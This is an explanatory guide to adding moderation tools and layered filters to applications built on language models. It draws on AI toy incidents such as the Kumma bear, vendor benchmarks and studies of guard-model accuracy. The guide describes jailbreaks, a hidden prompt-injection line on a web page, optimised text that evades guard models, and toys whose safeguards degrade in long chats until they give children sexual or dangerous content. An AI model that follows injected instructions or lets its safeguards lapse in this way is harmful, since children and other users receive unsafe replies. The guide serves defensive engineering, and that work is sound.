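# Layered safeguards for applications built on language models: adding moderation tools and choosing a model that resists jailbreaks

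## What an application developer inherits and what can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text and writes a reply to whatever text it receives. Training one is expensive, so most companies pay to use a model run by OpenAI, Google, Mistral or another firm. They send text to the model over the internet, receive text back, and build a product around the exchange, such as a tutor, a help desk or a talking toy. The firm that trains or hosts the model is the provider, and the firm that builds a product on it is the developer.

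A safeguard is any measure against harmful use or harmful output, inside the model or around it. The developer inherits the provider's safeguards, which stop much of this, but not all. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They triggered safeguards on all four and got past them on each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Layering means adding the developer's own safeguards to the inherited ones, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

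### The path of one message

Suppose a primary school buys a reading tutor app, and a pupil types in a question. The message first reaches the developer's code. The developer decides who may have an account, how long a message may be, and whether a moderation tool checks the message first. A moderation tool is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that sits outside the model and flags or blocks inputs, outputs or both. Some score text against a fixed list of categories, and others are language models themselves.

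The developer's code then assembles the model's input, which is usually much longer than the question. It adds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, such as to explain things to seven-year-olds. It also adds as much of the earlier conversation as the developer chooses to resend, and perhaps the text of chapter two. The code sends all of this through the provider's API (application programming interface), the channel by which one program calls another.

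The provider may run filters that check the bundle before the model reads it and check the reply afterwards. The provider decides what these filters look for and how strict they are, and may give the developer a few settings or none. The provider has also trained the model to refuse certain requests, and that tendency is stored in the same numerical weights that produce everything else the model writes. The developer can write a stricter system prompt or choose a different model, but has no setting that controls the refusal training itself.

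The reply returns to the developer's code just before the pupil sees it. At that point the developer can run a moderation tool on the reply, replace it with a stock sentence, or show it unchanged.

Another safeguard applies to developers' accounts rather than to individual messages. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a toy-safety survey by the US consumer group PIRG (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI monitors its services for policy violations. OpenAI can cut off a developer, but by then users have already read the model's replies.

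Refusal training, provider-side filters and developer-side moderation tools differ mainly in who sets the policy and what does the checking. Refusal training provides no separate check, because the model a user is trying to persuade also determines whether to refuse. A provider-side filter is separate from the model, but it applies the provider's policy to all its customers. A developer who adds a moderation tool writes or chooses its policy and decides what happens when the tool flags something.

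The last two can be hard to tell apart, because providers also supply moderation tools. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers are required to use them or whether they do. Such a tool counts here as a developer-side safeguard, even if the provider wrote it, because it has no effect until the developer's code calls it.

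Each of these safeguards can fail by letting harmful content through (a miss) or by flagging or blocking harmless content (a false alarm). When the model itself refuses a harmless request, the error is usually called over-refusal.

### Four sources of harm

In a plain harmful request, the user asks outright for something the application should not give. For example, a pupil asks the reading tutor for the answers to tomorrow's test. Providers train models to refuse requests of this kind, and input filters serve as a backup. But no provider has trained a model to protect this school's test, so the developer's own rules have to stop the tutor from giving out the answers.

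A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a tutoring application might refuse to give a pupil the answers to a test, then provide them when the pupil rephrases the request. Because jailbreaks attack the model's refusal training, the developer needs either a model that resists them better or a check outside the model. A moderation tool applied to the output can check for the answers themselves, however the pupil asked for them.

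According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as children on ChatGPT and counted 41% of the responses as harmful. The share rose to 82% when the group used what it called simple bypass techniques. These counts are the group's own, and they cover OpenAI's consumer app rather than products that other companies build. If they are roughly right, harmful responses were already a large problem before anyone tried a bypass.

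In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads while serving a user who means no harm. For example, a pupil might paste in a web page about foxes that contains a hidden line telling any AI model to end its answer by praising a certain brand of crayon. Checking the pupil's own question won't reveal the attack, because the question is harmless. Careful handling of untrusted text, meaning any text reaching the model that the developer did not write or check, should help, along with limits on what the model can do after reading it.

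Finally, an application can produce harmful output that nobody sought. Murray and colleagues found a mild case with Miko 3, a toy robot whose user age they had set to 5. When a tester said "Hey Miko, dance", the speech recognition misheard the robot's name as "CS GO", short for a shooting game intended for players of 17 and over, before any language model was involved. The robot then explained how players of that game taunt each other. A check on the output could have caught this if the developer had listed shooting games among the topics the robot should not discuss with a five-year-old.

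### Where the provider's safeguards stop fitting

That proviso applies well beyond one robot. If an adult cooking in a friend's kitchen asks where to find knives, refusing to answer would be an over-refusal, but the same question from a four-year-old talking to a teddy bear calls for a different response. A provider's filter has little information to distinguish the two unless the developer passes along who is speaking, and a model that answers is doing what its provider built it to do for adults. R.J. Cross of PIRG said that "underneath these toys are chatbots meant for adults" in ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*.

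Providers deal with this mostly by contract. OpenAI confirmed to Murray and colleagues that it lets no one under 13 use its models, and its usage policies require developers to "keep minors safe". In March 2026, PIRG published a follow-up report on the providers' terms. According to The Defender's *'Not for Kids': Adult-Only AI Is Quietly Powering Kids' Toys, Report Warns*, the report found that 20 toys on sale online used OpenAI's technology, and that some toys ran on Google's Gemini even though Google's terms forbid its use in products for under-18s. Contract terms do not check individual messages, and these findings suggest that they do not reliably stop the sale of products that break them.

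An application's rules may also be stricter than the provider's for reasons that have little to do with danger. The toy maker Curio tells parents in its app that its toys avoid adult themes, violence, politics and "other sensitive subjects". The provider of a general-purpose filter has no reason to block politics or religion. All three toys that PIRG was able to test answered questions about whether the events of the Bible happened. The answers were bland, and many parents would not mind them, but a developer who promises that its toys will avoid such subjects has to enforce that promise.

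The provider can also update or withdraw the model while the product is in use, and a developer's safety tests apply only to the version tested. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese article on AI toys, notes that oversight gets harder when a manufacturer updates the model or alters the service remotely. In the best-documented case of a toy going wrong, the customer could change the model too.

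### The Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could select other models through a web page. Murray and colleagues bought Kumma and three other toys for their November 2025 report, and fully tested all but one of the others, which could not stay connected to the internet. The toys' answers varied between runs, so the findings are examples of what each toy could produce and don't give a failure rate.

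When testers asked about dangerous household objects, Kumma on its default model told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. Miko 3 told them where to find matches and plastic bags. Curio's toy, a stuffed rocket named Grok (unrelated to the AI model), told them only where to find plastic bags. Early in a conversation, all three toys mostly deflected questions about sex, drugs and violence, though Kumma tended to offer some information before changing the subject.

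The most widely repeated detail was the bear's step-by-step explanation of how to light a match, but accounts of it often leave out which model was running. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) lists advice on igniting matches among the findings that led OpenAI to act. Murray and colleagues got that explanation while Kumma was running Mistral Large, from a different provider. If anything, this makes the case worse for FoloToy, because models from two companies gave answers unfit for a small child and whatever checks FoloToy had placed around them stopped neither. Unlike some of its competitors, FoloToy did not claim robust guardrails on its website.

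Conversation length made the largest difference. The testers held conversations of ten minutes to an hour with Kumma on GPT-4o. In one, they talked about a children's cartoon and tame ideas for a date, then raised a single sexual topic. The bear went into detail and asked about the user's own preferences. In longer sessions it became more explicit and introduced sexual themes that the testers had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and in one session the researcher pressed persistently. The case does not fit neatly under any of the four sources of harm, because the testers were probing as a jailbreaker would, but the bear itself added much of the worst material.

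OpenAI had acknowledged the general problem that August. Murray and colleagues quote its statement that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. The other two toys suggest that a developer can reduce this problem. Miko 3 carried almost nothing over from one prompt to the next, which made it less engaging to talk to but gave its safeguards little chance to weaken over a conversation. Curio's rocket could keep a conversation going and still kept to its limits in long sessions. With only three toys to compare, and the exact models behind two of them unclear, we cannot tell which design choice made the difference.

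PIRG announced on 14 November, the day after its report came out, that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma and then stopped selling all its products, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. A statement on FoloToy's website describes developer-side safeguards added after the problems came to light. The company said that it had carried out an internal safety audit, strengthened its content moderation, deployed new rules through its cloud system and begun to restore sales. A later post, FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families*, adds that end users cannot alter these protections and that the toys no longer depend by default on any one provider's model.

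The added safeguards seem to have helped. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article, reported that when PIRG tested the bear again that December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. But AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the relaunched bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese firm ByteDance. If the December bear was already running on Coze, the new test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added safeguards and how much from the different model.

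A year later PIRG tested seven toys and again found Kumma improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. But the bear probably still answers the simplest of the questions it handled badly in 2025. Nina Harbison of PIRG's Maryland branch said all seven toys had told testers where to find dangerous items such as matches, knives or bleach, Kiến Thức reports, and ConsumerAffairs appears to count Kumma among the seven.

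The worst results in the 2026 round came from two other products, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, both for children as young as three. Each began by treating the user as a child but lost that context as the conversation continued and eventually became sexually explicit. In *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, Cross told the television station KERO that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda also kept a memory of past conversations, so switching it off and on did not restore the safeguards, and a younger child could continue a conversation that an older sibling had started. A developer who tested either toy for only ten minutes would probably have missed these problems.

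## Moderation tools: what they detect and how often they are wrong

FoloToy announced that it had strengthened its content moderation, which could mean several different changes. A toy maker can send each reply to a free classifier with a fixed list of harms, or it can use a second language model to check replies against a policy written for a specific toy. Both tools work in much the same way. Each compares a text with one or more categories of unwanted content and returns a score or a label. If it returns a score, text that scores above a set threshold counts as harmful. The developer's code then blocks the text, shows it, or passes it to a person.

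### From a text to a verdict

OpenAI's Moderation API is a classifier that developers can use for free. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it has 13 categories. Six are broad (harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence), and the rest are narrower versions of these, such as sexual content involving minors. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The score measures confidence, not severity, so a mild but unmistakable fight scene can score high for violence. The API also uses OpenAI's own thresholds to return a yes or no for each category, plus an overall flag. Developers can use those flags or set different thresholds on the scores.

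OpenAI's fixed list of 13 categories covers only some of the Kumma bear's replies. The bear's explicit sexual talk belongs under the sexual category. Its directions for finding knives and matches belong under none of them, because a sentence about a kitchen drawer neither depicts violence nor teaches anyone to commit a crime. FoloToy would probably have missed that reply even if it had set every threshold much lower.

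OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores "as signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". One reason is that a refusal that discusses the harmful subject can trigger a flag. If a pupil asks the reading tutor about self-harm and the tutor gently declines and suggests talking to a teacher, a tool that blocks every flagged reply could remove the best answer available.

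OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the API, so developers may need to adjust their thresholds. The model has changed slowly so far. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes a model from September 2024 and gives test results from when that model was released.

The large cloud companies sell moderation alongside the models they host. Microsoft's Azure filter sorts text and images into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default, it filters text graded medium or above and images graded low or above. According to documentation from Writer, whose platform can call Azure's classifier, the tool blocks a text request if any one category reaches its threshold. Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* also lets developers train custom categories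 by supplying examples of content to block.

With only a few severity levels, a developer has only a few thresholds to choose from. If "medium" lets too much through and "low" blocks too much, the developer can't choose a setting between them. Fiddler's *2025 benchmarks report* criticizes both Azure and Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, for this. Fiddler sells a competing tool, but the limitation is real.

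Several companies publish guard models, which are language models used for moderation, for developers to run on their own machines. The best known is Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts prompts and replies into predefined categories. A guard model writes its verdict as a word, such as "unsafe", and a developer who wants a score can use the probability the model assigned to that word. However, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, found no clear evidence that these probabilities are calibrated. If they were, about 80% of messages with a score of 0.8 would be harmful.

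Other guard models return different kinds of verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial (Arora, 2025, *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*). Developers can then decide whether to treat controversial text as unsafe, as a toy maker might, or as safe, as a debating society might. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 gives developers more choice, because they can state a criterion in the prompt and the model returns yes or no depending on whether a text meets it (IBM Research, 2026, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*).

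### Tools that read the developer's own policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released a research preview of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built to apply whatever policy the developer writes. The developer's code sends the policy as the system message and the text to judge as the user message. The model reasons through the policy and returns a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that the policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and short examples of borderline cases. A policy for Kumma could forbid telling a child where to find sharp or flammable objects, and give an example of a forbidden reply and an example of an allowed one, such as "Ask a grown-up to cut it for you."

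The simplest output is a 0 or a 1. The developer can also ask for the number of the broken rule and a sentence of explanation, which helps a parent or reviewer understand why the bear stopped responding. A yes-or-no output has no numerical threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants a stricter tool has to rewrite the policy.

According to the guide, policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy, the guide says. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for teenage users on subjects such as dangerous challenges, graphic violence and romantic roleplay. A toy for three-year-olds would need stricter policies.

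Despite this flexibility, a model reasoning from a policy can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading model to developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier, or who care more about having decisions explained than about speed. Most small toy makers probably don't have enough examples.

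A cheaper kind of policy-reading tool, which its makers call a decision model, appeared in autumn 2026. The developer writes a question in ordinary language, and the model returns a probability instead of reasoning at length. The company TypeSafe released one named Jev in September. OpenAI made its own Decisions API generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The API accepts up to 400 questions in one request, so a toy maker could check a reply for knives, matches, politics and religion, with a separate threshold for each.

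Vendors market decision models for many jobs besides moderation, including routing customers' questions, but developers already have reason to compare them with ordinary moderation tools. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, Geada, Misiura and Cyril (2026) compare Jev with the guardrails of their own company, Red Hat, on safety performance, cost and speed.

### Recall, precision and rare harms

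Recall is the share of harmful messages that a tool flags, so a tool with 95% recall misses 5% of them. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and it depends on both the tool and how common harmful messages are.

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A tool with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 950 of the harmful messages but also flags 9,990 of the harmless ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged messages are harmful. A reviewer who took one minute per message would need 182 hours to check them all, about 166 of them for harmless messages.

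The general formula is:

precision = (recall × harmful share) / (recall × harmful share + false-alarm rate × harmless share)

If 100,000 of the million messages are harmful, the same tool's precision rises to 91%. So a vendor who tests on a collection in which half the messages are harmful will report a higher precision than most developers are likely to see.

In July 2026, NeuralTrust, which sells security tools for AI systems, tested its jailbreak detector on 10,800 jailbreak attempts and 10,800 harmless messages in nine languages. By its own figures, the detector caught 91.2% of the attempts and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless messages. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were jailbreak attempts, was therefore 97.8%. If only one message in a thousand were a jailbreak attempt, the same two rates would give a precision of about 4%.

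The developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this also lets more harmful messages through. The table compares three thresholds on the same million messages. The middle row is the example above, and the rates in the other two rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
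|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 150 more harmful messages, with about 60 extra false alarms for each one caught. Moving from the middle to the low one catches 40 more, with 999 extra false alarms for each. Whether the low threshold is acceptable depends on the harm. A developer might accept it for messages about suicide if a flag only makes the tutor add a helpline number, but reject it for swearing.

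The usual default threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, give the example of a model that scores every bad case 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold between those scores separates the cases perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 misses every bad one. They also tested six decision models on 100 records from a flat-letting assistant, looking for errors such as failed bookings. Only three models had a threshold at which both precision and recall reached 80%. The test was small and the task was not moderation, but a developer can use the same method to set a moderation tool's threshold. The developer collects real messages, labels them by hand, chooses the threshold using some of them and checks it on the rest.

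Requiring high precision can greatly reduce recall. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, by the email security company Abnormal, tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on hard cases. Abnormal wanted 99% precision because each false alarm removes a legitimate email from somebody's inbox. At that level, most of the models, including every open one that Abnormal ran itself, caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's Decisions API did much better. Reaching 99% precision is even harder in real inboxes, where a far larger share of the mail is harmless than in most test sets. If one message in a thousand is harmful and a tool catches half of those, 99% precision allows only about five false alarms per million messages.

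### What happens when outsiders test the tools

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest independent comparison discussed here. They collected more than 150 safety policies from eight domains, including social media, finance, education and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke each rule, and had each example rewritten into a harmless one on the same topic. They tested 19 moderation tools on the resulting set of more than 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful. Most of the researchers work at universities, though two also list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work.

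The table gives the recall of six of the tools in four domains.

| Tool | Social media messaging | Finance | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API (newer version) | 14.7% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9% | 53.0% | 43.9% | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 23.1% | 75.9% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85.1% | 77.1% | 65.2% | 86.2% |
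| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |

Some of the lowest figures are for harms that the tools have no category for. Azure caught none of the finance examples, as its documentation would lead a developer to expect, since it has no category for insider trading or money laundering. Similarly, the education examples include academic dishonesty and breaches of pupils' privacy, which OpenAI's 13 categories don't name. These tools are therefore the wrong choice for stopping a tutoring application from helping with cheating, even if they detect hate speech well.

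Azure and OpenAI also caught fewer than one in six harmful messages in social media messaging, where their categories fit better, so missing categories can't explain all the misses. The thresholds may be part of the cause. Kang and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no results, since some services don't provide scores, so they tested each tool at only one setting. A developer who lowered the thresholds would catch more harmful content but also get more false alarms.

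Granite Guardian had good recall but also raised many false alarms. Kang and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. If exactly half the education examples were harmful, Granite Guardian's F1 of 80.0% on them implies that it flagged about 27% of the harmless ones, and Bedrock's F1 implies about 11%. Pupils' ordinary questions would set off far fewer false alarms, because Kang and colleagues wrote the harmless examples to resemble harmful ones. But a tutor that discusses cheating, bullying or the history of war will meet some of the same difficult cases.

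F1 scores need careful reading because, on a test set that is half harmful, a tool that flags everything scores 67% and one that flags half the items at random scores 50%. Kang and colleagues conclude that a bigger guard model is not always better, partly because the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the larger one (48.5% against 42.3%). But the smaller version's precision, calculated from the published scores, was close to 50% in every domain I would expect a developer to care about, including finance, education and cybersecurity, which is about what random flagging would achieve. Their other comparison, in which the 3B version of Granite Guardian narrowly beat the 5B version, supports the claim better.

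Granite Guardian also did well on a second independent test, GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built from 40 datasets. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that versions of Granite Guardian took the top three places and six of the top ten. IBM is reporting its own result, but it did not design the test. A developer choosing an open guard model for plain harm detection has good reason to try Granite Guardian first.

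Performance also varies by category within a single domain. On policies for Instagram, the 19 tools averaged an F1 of 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. A new version of a tool may not improve in every category. Llama Guard's F1 on misinformation rose from 4.5% in its first version to 69.2% in its fourth, but its F1 on hate speech peaked at 77.7% in the third version and fell to 73.4% in the fourth. A developer who upgrades a guard model should rerun the tests for the categories that matter most to the application.

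OpenAI's own figures for its Moderation API also vary by category, so a single overall figure would hide large differences. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. The API scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.673 on instructions for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment. Part of the gap may come from the test set, because rare categories tend to score lower on this measure even when the classifier is equally good at separating them from other content.

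Results for gpt-oss-safeguard depend heavily on how OpenAI posed the task. The larger version reached an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of user questions to a chatbot. When OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right, accuracy fell to 46.3%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than that. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right about 47% of the time. Still, a toy maker that puts a dozen rules in one prompt can expect a fair number of replies to get at least one wrong verdict.

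There is less evidence on how well moderation tools work in different languages. GuardBench covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. OpenAI says that its current moderation model improved on its predecessor across forty languages, but that doesn't establish how accurate it is in any of them. On a translated test of general knowledge, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI points out that this test did not measure content classification, but a model that understands a language less well will probably judge messages in it less well too. A developer serving Yoruba speakers would therefore need to test with Yoruba messages.

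### Detecting an attack is a different task

A message can be an attack on an application without containing anything harmful. The hidden line about crayons on the fox web page contained no hate, violence or sex, and none of OpenAI's 13 categories covers it. A pupil who writes that he wants to hurt himself isn't attacking anything, but his message falls under a harm category.

Several companies treat detecting harmful text and detecting attacks on the model as separate tasks. Azure has one tool for harmful text and another, Prompt Shields, for prompt injection attacks. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) presents testing software with one benchmark for prompt injection and jailbreaks and another for toxicity. IBM's Granite Guardian models combine the two tasks. *Granite Guardian* (2025) lists jailbreak attempts alongside violence, profanity and social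 bias among the risks the models detect. A developer who uses a combined tool still needs a separate score for each task.

The only table that compares the big cloud services on attack detection comes from a competitor. GuardionAI's undated *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* ranks the company's own product, ModernGuard, first with 84.6% recall, ahead of Azure's Prompt Shield (27.9%), Google's Model Armor (10.7%) and Bedrock Guardrails (5.7%). If the last figure is even roughly right, Bedrock's 79.7% recall on harmful cybersecurity content in the test by Kang and colleagues did not indicate how well it detects attacks.

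I would not choose ModernGuard based on that table. Even if the figures are accurate, its false-alarm rate is a reason for caution. It flagged 16.3% of harmless messages, compared with 2.4% for Azure and 0.3% for Bedrock. If 1,000 of the application's million messages were attacks, ModernGuard would catch 846 of them but also flag about 163,000 harmless messages. A tutoring application could hardly block one harmless question in six. Bedrock would flag only about 3,000 harmless messages, but it would catch just 57 of the attacks, which isn't much protection.

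An attacker can also target the moderation tool itself. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five of the strongest tools had all flagged correctly and added text optimised to get them past the tools. The attack success rate, meaning the share of these examples that a tool then judged safe, averaged 92.8% for the 5B version of Granite Guardian, 77.6% for MDJudge 2, 67.7% for Aegis Defensive, 64.5% for a GPT-4o-based tool called LLM Guard, and 19.8% for WildGuard. Granite Guardian did very well on ordinary harmful content but was the worst of the five at resisting these attacks. A developer who mainly expects careless users and one who expects determined attackers could reasonably choose different tools.

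Guard models are vulnerable in this way partly because they process instructions and content as the same kind of text. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could get gpt-oss-safeguard to write a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger version resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, each less often than the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the results don't measure how often a message could stop the tool from flagging it. They do suggest that developers should test for that.

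### Who bears the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the errors affect some groups more than others. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may treat a sentence differently because it mentions a particular demographic group. If the training data contain many hateful sentences about a group, a classifier can learn to associate the group's name with hate and may then flag harmless messages by or about its members.

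To counter this, OpenAI wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier model's training data raised its average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says only that this reduced the bias to some degree. Developers can check for remaining bias by swapping the names of groups in harmless messages and comparing the scores.

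False alarms also accumulate for people who write a lot. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a pupil who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster. A child who keeps asking about a war her grandfather fought in may set off the violence category repeatedly, while a classmate who asks about horses never does. OpenAI suggests that developers can use the results to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. A developer who suspends accounts after three flags would then suspend the first child because of the subject she asks about.

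Even a correct flag can lead to the wrong action. OpenAI's category for self-harm intent covers messages in which people say they are harming themselves or intend to. If the tutor's code blocks everything in that category and shows a stock error message, it turns away a pupil when he asks for help. A better response would show him where to get help and alert a responsible adult.

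## Whether a second filter catches what the first one missed

A moderation tool with 95% recall misses one harmful message in 20. If that is too many, a developer can add a second tool with the same recall. If the two tools' misses are independent, only one harmful message in 400 gets past both.

Safety engineers call layering safeguards defence in depth. They often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where each safeguard has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with several that each fail 10% of the time. If the weaker techniques fail independently, three of them will all fail at once only 0.1% of the time. The paper is about methods of aligning models, and it treats their tendency to fail together as the weak point of this argument, a problem that filters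 share.

If each safeguard in a stack counts as a layer, the argument for stacking has four premises:

1. Each layer blocks something.
2. Layers miss different inputs.
3. An attacker cannot cheaply find an input that passes them all.
4. The added false alarms are bearable.

### Each layer blocks something

A developer who writes a stricter system prompt, or switches to a model with better refusal training, strengthens an existing layer without adding another. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares the language model to a doughnut, whose hole stands for random errors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In this comparison, extra training and pleading prompts are sprinkles, and a doughnut with sprinkles is still one slice, or layer, in the Swiss cheese model.

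A separate tool can also block almost nothing. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, both small open models from 2023. The seven were a guard model, two classifiers that read the language model's internal activity, two filters that look for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a tool that queries the model on several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. Of 800 attack prompts sent to Vicuna, the guard model blocked 786. Four of the other safeguards each let Vicuna's own reply through at least 770 times, so a developer who had installed only those four would have had very little protection against these attacks.

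But one of those four, a text filter, had blocked all 100 prompts from a different kind of attack. A layer that looks useless in one test may be the only one that stops another attack, so the premise is more plausible for a varied set of attacks than for any single attack.

Counting blocked prompts can also make a layer look better than it is. On Llama-2, one of the classifiers that read internal activity blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, yet the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard because Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. The developer needs to know how many harmful replies a layer prevented, which requires running the same prompts with and without it.

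Ordinary filters don't check for some kinds of harm. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 public incidents and assembled 68 conversations in which an application had harmed the company running it. Misinformation accounted for more than a third of the incidents. They ran ten moderation systems on the conversations and found a significant gap in protection. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, a second classifier for hate and violence is no more likely to flag the reply than the first.

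A layer's position also matters, because it can act only on the information it receives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with invented detection rates. In its example, the model alone lets through 80% of indirect prompt injections. Checking the user's message lowers this only to 76%, because the hidden instructions aren't in that message. Checking the output lowers it to 42%. None of these layers stops a user from retrieving someone else's documents, but an access rule on the documents stops 98% of attempts. Whatever the actual rates, the same limit applies to any application that reads documents.

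### Layers miss different inputs

Let p1 be the share of harmful inputs that tool 1 misses, and p2 the share that tool 2 misses. If both tools check the same inputs, the share that gets past both is:

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The product p1·p2 is the joint miss rate when the tools' misses are unrelated. To calculate the correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), the developer records a 1 for each harmful input a tool missed and a 0 for each one it caught, then correlates the two tools' results. A ρ of 0 means one tool is equally likely to miss an input whether or not the other missed it. A positive ρ means the tools tend to miss the same inputs, and a negative ρ means each tends to catch what the other misses.

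The terms p1(1−p1) and p2(1−p2) are the variances of the two columns. Multiplying ρ by the square root of their product gives the rate of joint misses beyond what would be expected if the tools missed independently. ρ can reach 1 only when the two tools miss equally often, because a tool that misses more must miss some inputs that the other catches.

Vendors usually publish p1 and p2 but not ρ, so developers can't calculate the joint miss rate. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 17.3%, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 34.5%. At 34.5%, ShieldGemma would miss everything that Llama Guard misses, so adding ShieldGemma to Llama Guard would not catch any more harmful items.

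Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured how often layers miss the same action. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) might propose, such as running a command that deletes a database. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others were judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict.

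| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if unrelated | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

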